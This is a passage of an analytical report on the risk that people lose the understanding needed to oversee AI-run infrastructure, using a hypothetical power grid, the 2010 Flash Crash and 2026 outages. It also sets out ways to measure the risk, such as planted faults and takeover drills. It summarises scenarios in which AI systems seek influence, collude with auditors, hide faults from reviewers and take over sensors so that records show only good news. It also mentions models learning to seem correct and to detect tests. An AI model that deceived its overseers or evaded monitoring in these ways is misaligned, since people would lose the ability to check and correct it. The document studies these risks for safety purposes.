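Some damage would also remain after people regained control. Suppose the bad settings left faulty equipment connected and 200 large transformers burned out. If the continent had 50 spares and factories could deliver ten more a month, replacing them all would take 15 months. Skilled engineers could help a great deal by working out how to share the remaining capacity, but they couldn't speed up the deliveries.

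### Switching a system off and living without it

In the grid example, the managers can switch off the AI whenever they like, but they can't run the grid afterwards. Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, shows how good an off switch can be. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that it covers research jobs, such as training experiments and evaluations. Each job has an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After a decision to stop the job, the model can keep producing output for at most 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

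Deciding to stop can take much longer than 35 seconds. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, its teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This total of one hour doesn't include any time before the concern surfaced.

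OpenAI can stop these jobs because nobody's water or heating depends on them. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Such decisions cost the company money and delay its research, but other people can wait for the results.

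Control Room also refuses all requests if it breaks down. That is a sensible precaution for research, but a grid controller that did the same could cause a blackout.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet feel strong pressure to leave it running because there is no workable alternative. Suppose the grid's managers think there is a 10% chance that the AI is slowly damaging the network. If switching it off would mean 60 days without power, they would probably leave it on, and they might be right to. If it would mean two difficult days of manual operation, they could switch it off on suspicion alone. A good fallback therefore makes people more willing to switch the AI off, and it also limits the harm when the AI fails by itself.

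### Sudden failure and permanent drift

The continental blackout is an example of sudden failure, in which the AI stops working or makes the same mistake everywhere at once. Lost understanding could also lead to permanent drift, in which the systems keep running but nobody can tell whether they still serve people.

Suppose the grid's AI has to keep costs low and the supply reliable. Over 30 years it gradually invests more in lines to large factories, whose demand is easy to predict, and less in lines to small towns. There are no major blackouts, but people find it harder to live and work in the towns. The managers ask whether a different plan would be better. Only the AI can calculate what the alternatives would cost, and the managers can't check its answer.

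People would notice some kinds of drift without any technical knowledge. For example, they don't need to understand power engineering to notice that their electricity bill has doubled. An improvement that never happened is much harder to notice. An economy that grows by 2% a year becomes about 2.7 times as large in 50 years, while one that grows by 3% becomes about 4.4 times as large. If bad AI management caused the slower growth, people would end up with about 39% less than they could have had, but they might still be satisfied because they would be much richer than their grandparents.

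Whether drift counts as a catastrophe depends partly on what people value. Barrett and colleagues describe a common view that losing control puts a system in a hazardous state, which may or may not lead to harm. On this view, a society that is served well by a grid nobody can judge has been lucky, but has not yet suffered a disaster. Other writers consider the loss of control a harm in itself. The argument about lost understanding can hold without that stronger view, but only if drift makes people's lives much worse than they could have been.

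The two endings also differ in how likely they are to be permanent. After a sudden failure, the survivors would know something had gone wrong and would have good reason to relearn what they had forgotten. Drift might never cause a recognizable disaster, but it could last much longer because nobody would know what to correct. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failing to recover for a long time does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that drift would be permanent has to explain why no later generation would learn to check the system, or build another one to compare it with.

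Drift can also lead to sudden failure. Chin describes a gradual loss of control in which less severe disruptions weaken a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. For example, an AI that postponed maintenance for years could weaken a power grid until it failed in a heatwave it would once have survived.

### The 2010 Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. According to the official account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to match 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it sold faster when trading volume rose.

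The E-mini's price fell by 5.1% in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised, and it rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Some individual shares kept falling for a while, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 p.m. most prices were back to normal. The Dow Jones index closed 348 points down, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015).

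Explaining the crash took much longer. Staff of the two market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, released a preliminary report after 12 days (SEC, 2010) and their main findings after almost five months. The New York Times, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), concluded that the report blamed a single firm's attempt to reduce its risk, not market manipulation.

Almost five years after the crash, the explanation changed again. The CFTC (2015) accused a British trader of contributing to it by placing very large sell orders and cancelling most of them before anyone could accept them. Miedema and Lynch report in *U.K. speed trader arrested over role in 2010 'flash crash'* that US regulators had never before alleged that manipulation played a role in the crash.

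The five-second pause worked without any of these explanations. It gave buyers time to return, which would have helped whether the cause was a clumsy sale, a manipulator or both. Regulators also added safeguards before they had a full explanation. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June, months before the main findings, the SEC approved rules to halt trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. This is good evidence against the fourth premise, at least for systems that can pause.

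But the people who designed the pause already knew that falling prices could cause further falls. They could also stop the market for five seconds without hurting anyone, and traders could use prices from a few minutes earlier to judge what a share was worth. A grid operator cannot pause a city's electricity supply as safely, and has no recent market price to use in judging whether a protection setting is right.

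Chin presents the Flash Crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because automated trading became entrenched over years and then went wrong within minutes. The comparison is reasonable, though Chin acknowledges that nobody lost their life or autonomy. The crash is also weak evidence about deskilling, because there is no sign that traders or regulators had forgotten anything. People can lack knowledge for other reasons, such as restricted data: Kirilenko and colleagues could not directly estimate one of the costs that high-speed traders may impose on other traders, because the CFTC had cut off academics' access.

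### The November 2026 outages

In November 2026, a series of technology failures looked more like what the argument predicts. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) describes problems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other organizations within about a week. A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped takeoffs nationwide for more than four hours. According to TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026), the researcher Rohit Krishnan found that it was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013.

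The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked, and the organisations gave different causes. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) summarises several of them. Microsoft blamed a software defect, a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity, and said AI agents had not caused its outage. A newly installed router flooded the air traffic control network with data. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to a software patch. JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Apple a faulty internal update.

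The timing could easily be a coincidence, because one of the almost 700 weeks since August 2013 had to be the worst.

AI may still have played an indirect part by finding more flaws for people to fix. Microsoft's November security update addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier. Observer describes technology staff who have to test these fixes while finishing existing projects and launching new AI ones. It suggests that this pressure contributed to some of the outages, but offers no inside evidence. If the pressure did contribute, the staff may have been overloaded without having lost any skill.

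In one respect the outages count against the argument, because the major services came back within hours or days and several organisations soon named specific causes. They evidently still had people who could find and repair faults. Nothing in the official explanations suggests that AI was running the systems that failed. But Microsoft's defect was in a network fix it had started installing during the summer, which shows that competent engineers can miss a fault for months. The outages also showed that the failure of one widely used service can affect many people.

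### Would people correct the problem in time?

The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* reports that some Americans responded to the November outages by rushing to buy food, water and batteries, and that members of Congress doubted the official explanations. If people react this strongly to a few days of disruption, they might not passively accept decades of growing dependence on AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this point more broadly about scenarios in which AI gradually weakens society or takes away people's influence. Jedlička objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse, such as growing dependence on AI, but leave out negative feedback, in which harm provokes a reaction that reduces it. People in the scenarios mostly watch, although in real life they strike, protest, vote and sometimes break machines.

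Jedlička's historical examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who attacked machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In a more recent example, American screenwriters demanded rules in 2023 to protect them from AI. Jedlička thinks many of the workers AI now threatens may be better able to organise because they are highly skilled professionals.

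Protests against AI are usually about jobs, pay or freedom, and are unlikely to be about engineers losing the ability to check a power grid's protection settings. Such protests could still preserve understanding by accident. If a union stops a grid operator from replacing its engineers, those engineers also stay in practice. But a small group of specialists may have little bargaining power, and a public angry about a blackout can force the government to act without knowing what the government should do.

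Jedlička's point about differences between countries is more helpful here. The United States, China and the European Union have different laws and institutions, so they will probably adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. If one country kept training engineers to run its grid by hand, others could ask it for help after a sudden failure. They could also look for drift in their own grids by comparing them with that country's. This would be less useful if the countries had all bought their AI from the same company.

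Resistance can also fail. Jedlička accepts that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only a short-lived direct effect, and that governments can suppress a revolt and end up stronger. Societies have often escaped technological traps before, but Jedlička warns against assuming they always will, because only the societies that survived can draw that lesson. People may also recognise a harm only after the technology is entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels. Jedlička makes a good case that a smooth slide into dependence is unlikely, but not that people would correct the problem in time.

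Self-interest may lead to correction more dependably than protest does. A bank that can't process payments loses customers, and an operator that causes blackouts has to answer to regulators. Companies and governments often respond to failures. After the Flash Crash and several later problems, US regulators in 2014 required exchanges to test their trading systems routinely. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after a July 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face showed that it should not rely solely on isolating its models.

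These incentives work best when a failure is obvious, the organisation responsible bears the consequences, and someone knows how to fix it. The first failure also has to be small enough to leave people time to learn from it. A bad setting for heatwaves might do no harm until it blacked out the continent. Permanent drift is even harder to correct, because no single failure would prompt anyone to look for it.

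An organisation that responds to every failure may still not become safer, because a sensible fix can make the next failure harder to handle. Suppose an investigation finds that a manager's mistake caused a small blackout, and the operator responds by giving the AI more authority. Small blackouts will become rarer, so people will get less practice at dealing with them.

An operator could avoid some of this by creating small interruptions on purpose. Each spring, when demand is low, it could switch off the AI in one region and have people run the grid by hand, with experienced staff and a backup controller ready to step in. The staff would get practice, and the operator would learn whether restoring manual operation takes two days or 60. But the exercise would cost money and might occasionally cause a real outage, which would be hard to explain to customers who had not had a blackout in 20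 years.

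## Whether this risk is distinct from misalignment, misuse and disempowerment

An operator that switches off its AI each spring is preparing for the AI to fail for any reason. Much research on catastrophic AI risk instead starts with possible causes: an AI pursuing aims nobody intended (misalignment), someone using AI to do harm (misuse), or people losing their influence over society (disempowerment). If lost understanding leads to disaster only through one of these, researchers working on that problem may already be addressing the loss of understanding.

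Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways humans might lose control of AI. In a comment on it, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked whether calling something a separate problem, rather than a factor that makes another problem worse, should change what people do. For the grid's operator, the answer could determine whether it spends its safety budget on a better-tested AI or on engineers who can run the grid without one.

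### What would make it distinct

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability, and threats to human autonomy as a systemic risk, along with effects on jobs.

The grid example doesn't fit well in either the section on loss of control or the section on autonomy. The first covers only "active" cases, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. According to a footnote, the section on autonomy partly covers "passive" cases, in which people lose control by relying too heavily on AI. But that section is mostly about individuals, including their critical thinking and emotional dependence on chatbots. It briefly mentions that weaker decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI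 in critical sectors, and describes such society-wide effects as "highly speculative".

Experts have not settled how to classify lost understanding, but that does not make it a separate risk. Chin separates six catastrophic risks using seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether one AI or many cause it. Each risk differs from the others on at least one dimension. This standard is too easy to meet here, because the values Chin lists allow 192 combinations. For example, Chin's entries for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks differ only in whether the attacker must be human.

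Three harder questions are more useful:

- Could lost understanding cause a catastrophe if the other risk were absent?
- Would it leave different evidence?
- If people completely solved the other problem, would lost understanding still be dangerous?

The first and last questions can have different answers, because the remedy for one problem sometimes fixes another by accident.

### Misalignment

In the first part of Christiano's 2019 essay, people train AI on goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, and fall short of what they really want, such as reducing actual crime. For a while they notice the difference and choose better measures. As society grows more complicated, choosing measures becomes too hard for people, so they hand the task to systems trained on yet more measures. Christiano thinks there may be no clear moment when everyone agrees that something has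 gone wrong.

In the second part, some AI systems seek influence. Developers may select such systems by accident, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. People who can no longer outthink these systems cannot remove them. Later, a war or a cyberattack could set off failures in many systems at once. Military leaders might then give an order that no system carries out, which would leave them with what this report calls formal authority without effective control.

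*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) develops the first part in more detail. People can't evaluate the factories that AI designs and runs, so they judge the AI by results. Early on, an AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors. People respond by penalising any fraud they discover and adding cameras and audits.

This works for a time, but eventually people can't tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons without asking another AI. Some AI auditors report no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. In the end the machines take over the sensors, and the records show only good news while people are dead or powerless. Christiano did not present this as the most likely future, and expected alignment to be easier and the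 outcome to be better than in the story.

In both works, lost understanding lets misaligned systems escape correction, but the misalignment causes the damage. If the factories' AI had really been working for people's benefit, the story could have ended with people living well among machines they didn't understand. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, says such a world is not inherently bad and points out that most people already have little idea what goes on in an Amazon warehouse. These stories therefore support the view that lost understanding is closely linked to misalignment, but not that it is a separate risk.

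The 2023 talk also describes how lost understanding could cause misalignment. The less people understand a task, the more they have to train AI on the results of its decisions. An AI penalised for bad behaviour might learn to behave well or to stop people from noticing when it behaves badly. Christiano says it is unclear which it would learn.

However, the blackout in the grid example could happen without misalignment. The AI could be pursuing the aim its operator intended but using the wrong figure for how much current a line can carry in extreme heat. Calling every harmful error misalignment would make the word cover any harmful bug in any program.

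Evidence of lost understanding would also differ from evidence of misalignment, at least before a disaster. Testing the managers without the AI could show that they had lost their skill even if the AI were perfectly aligned. After a disaster, investigators could compare the AI's fault rate in settings it had been told someone would check with its rate in settings it had been told nobody would. Honest errors should be about as common in both groups. If investigators found 4 faults per 1,000 in the first group and 40 per 1,000 in the second, they would have reason to suspect more than honest error. But someone would still need to understand the system well enough to find the faults.

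### Would an aligned AI make lost understanding harmless?

The best argument against treating lost understanding as a separate risk is that a truly aligned AI would keep the managers informed. It would tell them that heat reduces a power line's capacity, explain its proposals in terms they could follow, say how confident it was and warn them about faults. Their ignorance would then be no more dangerous than the medical ignorance of a patient with an excellent doctor.

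The careers organisation 80,000 Hours includes a general version of this argument in a profile also called *Gradual Disempowerment*: if people avoid the other risks from AI, advanced AI may help them solve this kind of problem by default. The researcher Carl Shulman had made a similar point in a comment on Christiano's 2019 essay. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the earlier damage, so a society would not stay half in control for long.

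One reply is that people must know an AI is aligned before they can safely depend on its warnings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In another experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. The agent looked aligned until they moved the coin, when it ignored the coin and went to the old place. AI models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of alignment than it used to be.

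This is a strong reason to keep people able to check the AI's work until someone can verify its alignment. But it does not make lost understanding a separate risk, because trusting the AI without proof would do no harm if it happened to be aligned. Verifying alignment also requires knowledge of the AI model rather than of the grid.

Lost understanding could contribute to a catastrophe without any misalignment, because an aligned AI can be wrong or unavailable. It can warn people only about faults it can detect, and asking another AI may not help if that AI misses the same faults. A cyberattack could also disable the AI, or its developer could go bankrupt.

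A defender of the objection could answer that an aligned AI would probably allow for its own mistakes and advise the operator to keep some engineers in practice. But the operator would still have to take the advice and pay for it, and the AI might underestimate how often it was wrong. A better answer is that a very capable AI might make so few serious errors that the remaining risk would be tiny. Lost understanding would then be distinct from misalignment but not very important.

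People's aims also change. Suppose a country decides after a hard winter that it would rather pay more for electricity than risk another long blackout. Managers who don't know what a more robust grid would look like may not know what to ask the AI for. This reply is weaker, because an AI aligned with what people want now would describe the options and help them choose, and one that stuck to the old aim would be misaligned. Still, people who know very little may never think of wanting something different, and an AI that suggested new aims would be influencing what they want.

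The last reply is that losing understanding undermines legitimacy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats competence, which includes understanding, as part of what allows people to make choices that are really their own. Voters who approve a plan for the power grid that none of them can follow have not given informed consent, even if the plan works. That may be a serious loss of self-government, but it is not the large-scale death or collapse that the argument predicts. Informed consent also requires less knowledge than engineering does. A patient should know the risks of an operation and the alternatives to it, but doesn't need to know how to perform it.

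80,000 Hours accepts that a society run by benevolent AI could look like a utopia, and that people might one day decide to hand over control. That decision would mean more if people made it while they could still judge what they were agreeing to.

The objection is therefore largely right about an AI that people know to be aligned. Such an AI would remove much of the danger, but people would still be at risk when it made an honest mistake or was unavailable.

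### Misuse

Lost understanding is easier to separate from misuse. A bad setting can black out the grid without anyone attacking it. Even if developers and police stopped every malicious user, the managers would be no better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

The remedies have little in common either. Chin lists checking customers' identities, detecting malicious use and securing the models as ways to manage intentional harm. None of these would help people understand how a power network behaves. But lost understanding would help an attacker. If the managers can't tell a dangerous setting from a safe one, a saboteur can hide a dangerous setting among hundreds of others and expect them to approve it.

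The evidence would usually differ, because an intruder may leave traces such as a stolen password or a changed file. But investigators can take years to find them, as they did after the Flash Crash.

### Ordinary accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have catastrophic accidents even if nobody involved is malicious or unusually careless. As Chin summarises the theory, these systems are both complex and tightly coupled, which means that one event leads quickly to the next and leaves people little time to step in. Small failures can then combine in ways nobody foresaw. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" because such systems should be expected to have them.

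Perrow's best-known example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took this to mean it was shut. Other instruments seemed to show too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak, and part of the reactor core melted.

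These operators had trained for the job and had not handed it over to AI. They failed to understand what was happening because the plant had entered a state that neither they nor its designers had expected. An investigator who looked only at the grid's blackout might conclude, perhaps correctly, that the grid's operators had failed to understand it for the same reason.

Of the four risks, ordinary accidents are the hardest to separate from lost understanding. Something besides the managers' ignorance has to go wrong before a grid blacks out, and if no misaligned AI or attacker is responsible, most people would call the blackout an accident. Permanent drift is the exception, because the grid never breaks down.

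Preventing normal accidents would also remove most of the danger, because managers would have less to learn about a simpler grid, and more spare capacity would give them more time to find a fault.

The difference is clearest after an accident, when lost understanding could stop people from learning how to make the system safer. Investigators worked out what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island, and before the end of 1979 the US nuclear industry had founded an institute to improve training and share lessons between plants. They could do this because plenty of people still understood reactors. If a whole industry had lost that knowledge, it might have to ask the AI what had gone wrong and trust the answer.

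Perrow's theory predicts accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems even when the staff are experienced. If lost understanding adds to the problem, newer staff should be worse than their predecessors at finding faults without AI, and recovery from similar failures should get slower over the years.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence because states and companies no longer need them. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. The paper puts more weight on how much states and companies depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often respond less to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, many other states might also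 become less responsive.

Kulveit and colleagues stress that disempowerment could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions, so aligning each one would not be enough to prevent it. The argument about lost understanding is similar in this respect, but people can lose power without losing understanding, and vice versa.

People can lose influence over a system without losing their understanding of it, and the reverse can also happen. A town full of power engineers could see exactly why the grid's AI is letting their lines decay but be unable to get anyone to fix it, because the government gets its money from AI companies and no longer needs the town's taxes or labour. In a country whose government quickly does whatever the voters ask, people could still lose their electricity for two months if nobody can recognise a dangerous protection setting.

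In practice, people would probably lose understanding and influence together, because both losses begin when AI takes over their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to invest less in skills as soon as AI seems likely to replace workers. They also treat incomprehensible government as a symptom of disempowerment, suggest the complexity of legislation as one measure of it, and propose requiring AI systems or their outputs to be understandable. The 80,000 Hours profile gives an example of both losses at once, in which officials realise they don't understand the AI running important services well enough to change what it does.

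How distinct the risk is therefore depends on how it ends. A sudden blackout could kill people who still had full control of their government. Permanent drift is much harder to distinguish from disempowerment, because citizens who regained real power over the grid's investments could also hire experts to look for better plans, though those experts would need time to learn.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route to disaster, "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a further shock. Much writing about existential risk from AI instead imagines one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

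The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has already spread propaganda, destroyed jobs, made surveillance routine and damaged trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and countries that no longer trust one another fail to cooperate and go to war.

Knowledge matters in this scenario mainly because people can't tell real documents and messages from fakes. Kasirzadeh does not suggest that engineers have forgotten how to run the grids. If they had, the blackouts would last longer and do more damage. Accumulative risk describes how harms combine, not what causes each one, so lost understanding could be one of those harms and still be distinct from the others.

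Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its chance to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies worldwide. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, which is also the hardest step to support in the argument about lost understanding.

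| Other risk | Could lost understanding cause a catastrophe without it? | Would the evidence differ? | Would lost understanding still be dangerous if people solved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Yes, through honest errors or outages | Yes before a disaster, less clearly afterwards | Yes, but much less so |
| Misuse | Yes | Usually, though an attacker can be hard to find | Yes |
| Ordinary accidents | Only through drift | Partly, in staff's skills and in recovery times | Mostly no |
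| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, through a sudden failure | Yes for a sudden failure, hardly for drift | Yes for a sudden failure, less so for drift |

### Lost understanding as a risk factor

None of the four risks fully covers lost understanding. But except in the case of drift, something else has to start the disaster, whether a misaligned AI, an attacker or an honest mistake. Lost understanding therefore looks more like a risk factor, which is how Critch and Krueger treat enfeeblement.

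Part of the disagreement is about the word "risk". Kasirzadeh notes that people use it for an unwanted event, the cause of one, its probability, or its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. The grid's blackout, as an event, is an accident like many others, but lost understanding is a different cause from a faulty valve or a malicious user, and people would have to deal with it differently.

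The loss of human understanding can still be important if it is a risk factor. Untreated HIV, for example, usually kills by leaving people unable to fight off other infections. Doctors treat the virus itself because otherwise they would have to treat one infection after another.

A simple formula shows how a risk factor can matter this much:

Chance of catastrophe ≈ sum over all faults of (f × m × r)

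For each kind of fault, f is the chance that it occurs, m is the chance that people then miss it until it does serious damage, and r is the chance that they then fail to recover before the damage becomes catastrophic. Adding the results overstates the total, because two catastrophes could happen in the same period, but the difference is tiny when the chances are small.

The table applies the formula to the grid over 50 years. All the chances in it are invented.

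| Fault | f | m and r with understanding | Chance of catastrophe | m and r without understanding | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with hidden aims | 2% | 40%, 50% | 0.40% | 70%, 75% | 1.05% |
| Sabotage | 5% | 20%, 5% | 0.05% | 40%, 20% | 0.40% |
| Honest error by the AI | 10% | 10%, 2% | 0.02% | 50%, 20% | 1.00% |
| Unforeseen interaction | 10% | 30%, 2% | 0.06% | 50%, 10% | 0.50% |
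| Total | | | 0.53% | | 2.95% |

Losing understanding makes a catastrophe more than five times as likely here, even though every fault is as common as before. The increase is this large because people get worse at both noticing faults and recovering from them, and the formula multiplies the chance of missing a fault by the chance of failing to recover from it. For honest errors, this product (m × r) rises 50-fold, from 0.2% to 10%.

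Losing understanding of the grid also changes which faults matter most. While people understand it, hidden aims account for three-quarters of the chance of catastrophe, so an operator would be right to worry mainly about misalignment. When people no longer understand it, that share falls to a little over a third. If developers then eliminated both misalignment and sabotage, the chance of catastrophe would still be 1.5%, compared with 0.08% if people had kept their understanding.

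However, Christiano's talk gives some reason to fear that training AI on results people can't evaluate would raise the first factor, the chance of hidden aims. If that chance doubled from 2% to 4%, the total without understanding would rise from 2.95% to 4.0%.

AI could also make faults rarer, which is the best reason to think the trade might be worthwhile. Suppose engineers who ran the grid themselves would catch and recover from their own errors as well as the table assumes they do with the AI's. After they lost their understanding, the AI would have to make honest errors one-fiftieth as often as they did to keep the overall chance of a catastrophe from such errors the same. A very good AI might manage that. If it made them a tenth as often, the grid would have far fewer errors, but the overall chance of a catastrophe from them would be five times as high.

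The operator might be able to lower the risk without restoring everyone's understanding. Suppose a backup controller reduced r to 2% for honest errors and unforeseen interactions, even though the managers still missed half of both. The total risk would fall from 2.95% to 1.65%. Most of the remaining risk would come from hidden aims, which a backup might do little to stop if the same AI had designed it.

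## What measurements would count for or against the concern

The grid's operator could replace some of those made-up probabilities with measurements. It could plant known faults among the AI's proposals to see how often the grid's managers miss one, and hold drills to see how long they take to restore the supply by hand. Poor results alone would not support the whole argument. If it is right, people would do better while they have AI, but worse than before if they lost it. Restoring manual operation would also take longer than emergency supplies last, and backups and other independent checks would not make up for what people miss. For the argument to hold for whole societies, all of this would have to be true in several vital sectors at once, such as power, finance and software.

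Other explanations predict different results. If managers miss faults because they are overloaded, they should catch them when given enough time. If the grid is too complicated for anyone, managers who learned the job before AI should miss about as many faults as those who learned it afterwards. If AI has harmlessly taken over a job that people no longer need to do, managers may become much worse at finding faults unaided, but a backup controller will restore the supply within a day.

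### Planting known faults

Real faults may be too rare to test staff on, so Gan and Gan suggest planting errors. The organisation chooses a kind of error, such as a protection setting that fails in extreme heat. It decides how quickly staff must catch the error and what information they would still have if the automated checker failed. Experts verify a set of proposals that the staff have never seen, then add the error to some of them. The staff review some proposals with the checker and others without it.

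The organisation also has to count false alarms, which Gan and Gan combine with the detection rate in a standard measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of faulty cases rejected) − z(share of good cases rejected)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. People who can't tell faulty proposals from good ones reject both equally often and score zero. A team that rejects 70% of faulty proposals and 30% of good ones scores about 1.05. A team that rejects only 50% of faulty proposals but just 5% of good ones scores 1.645, so it is better at telling the two kinds apart.

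Gan and Gan's worked example uses the organisation with the middle checker from their simulation:

| | Faults caught | Good proposals rejected | d′ | d′ squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checker | 50.0% | 5% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| With the checker | 91.1% | 5% | 2.993 | 8.96 |

The last column is useful because the squares of d′ from independent sources add up in the model, so the checker contributes 6.25 of the 8.96, or about 70% of the evidence. People with no special training could supply 0.25 of the remaining 2.71, and the staff's skill supplies the other 2.46.

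A test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases would give only a rough estimate of these figures. The standard error of the unaided d′ would be about 0.25, so if the staff wrongly rejected 5% of good proposals, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. That is precise enough to show that they fall well short of a 90% target, but not to detect one period's loss of skill in the simulation, which would lower detection from 50.0% to about 45%. By the same approximation, a loss that small would be barely detectable with 3,700 cases of each kind in each test. The organisation could instead wait longer between tests or pool the results of many reviewers. Adding clean cases also helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. With 400 clean cases, the standard error falls to 0.16.

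The organisation should also test the checker by itself. If the checker scores 6.25 alone but adds only 4 when staff use it, the staff may be deferring to its mistakes, or its evidence may overlap with what they already know. If the checker gives only a pass or a fail, that lack of detail may explain some of the shortfall. Retesting it on recent work can show whether it has become unreliable without anyone noticing.

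Staff may do better in a test than at work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less. A manager who knows that half the test cases are faulty will also expect to find faults, while on the job perhaps one proposal in 1,000 is bad. The operator could reduce both problems by hiding a few faults in ordinary work, as long as software stopped them before they reached the grid.

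AI companies could run a similar test on their own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests instructing an AI to sabotage experiments in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems and counting how often the company's oversight catches it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this mainly tests automated oversight. A company could get a high score even if none of its researchers understood the experiments.

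### Following reviewers for years

A single test can measure people's skill but can't show whether AI reduced it. Gan and Gan propose introducing an AI checker to teams in random order, testing everyone before it arrives, and continuing to test them without it for years. Every team would eventually get the checker, but researchers could first compare teams that had used it for two years with teams still waiting. They could also give a randomly chosen group extra training to see whether it made up for the lost practice.

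The concern would be weaker if skill stayed stable despite less practice, or if cheap training preserved it. Finding that supposedly independent checks share errors would support the wider concern, but it would count against Gan and Gan's model because their method of adding up evidence would then be wrong.

A result should change a reader's mind much more if the study used random assignment. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a checker erodes skill in some job, and that if it does, a study has an 80% chance of finding a fall in unaided detection. In a simple before-and-after study, like the one of Polish colonoscopies, there might also be a 60% chance of finding a fall even if the checker does not erode skill, for example because the patients changed. Finding a fall should then raise the reader's estimate only to about 36%. If a randomised study cut that 60% to 5%, the same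 finding should raise the estimate to about 87%.

It may be hard to find people willing to be tested without AI. METR (2026) began a trial in August 2025 to measure how AI affects programmers' speed, but concluded that its data were unreliable, mainly because a growing number of programmers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Those programmers may still have been able to do so, but if the people who depend most on AI stay away, a study of volunteers will overestimate how well people can check work without it. Employers can avoid this problem by making the test part of the job, as it already is for reactor operators.

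### Takeover drills

Gaube and colleagues describe three ways human oversight can reduce harm. People can take over when the AI fails, catch its errors, or work with it to do better than either would alone. Planted faults test only whether people can catch errors, so an operator also needs drills to test whether people can take over.

A drill would support the concern if restoring manual operation of a power grid took longer than hospitals and water companies could manage without power, or if it took longer every year even though the grid had changed little. It would count against the concern if staff who had never worked without AI could restore power with days to spare.

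A successful drill can be too reassuring, though. Everyone in a planned exercise knows that the AI is off, so the drill shows how long it takes to restore the grid but not how long it takes to notice that something is wrong. The operator may also choose its best staff, a mild spring day and a single region whose neighbours can help. It would have none of these advantages if a heatwave blacked out a continent. A more realistic test would use a full-scale simulator and introduce a fault without warning, on an ordinary shift, with no help from neighbours.

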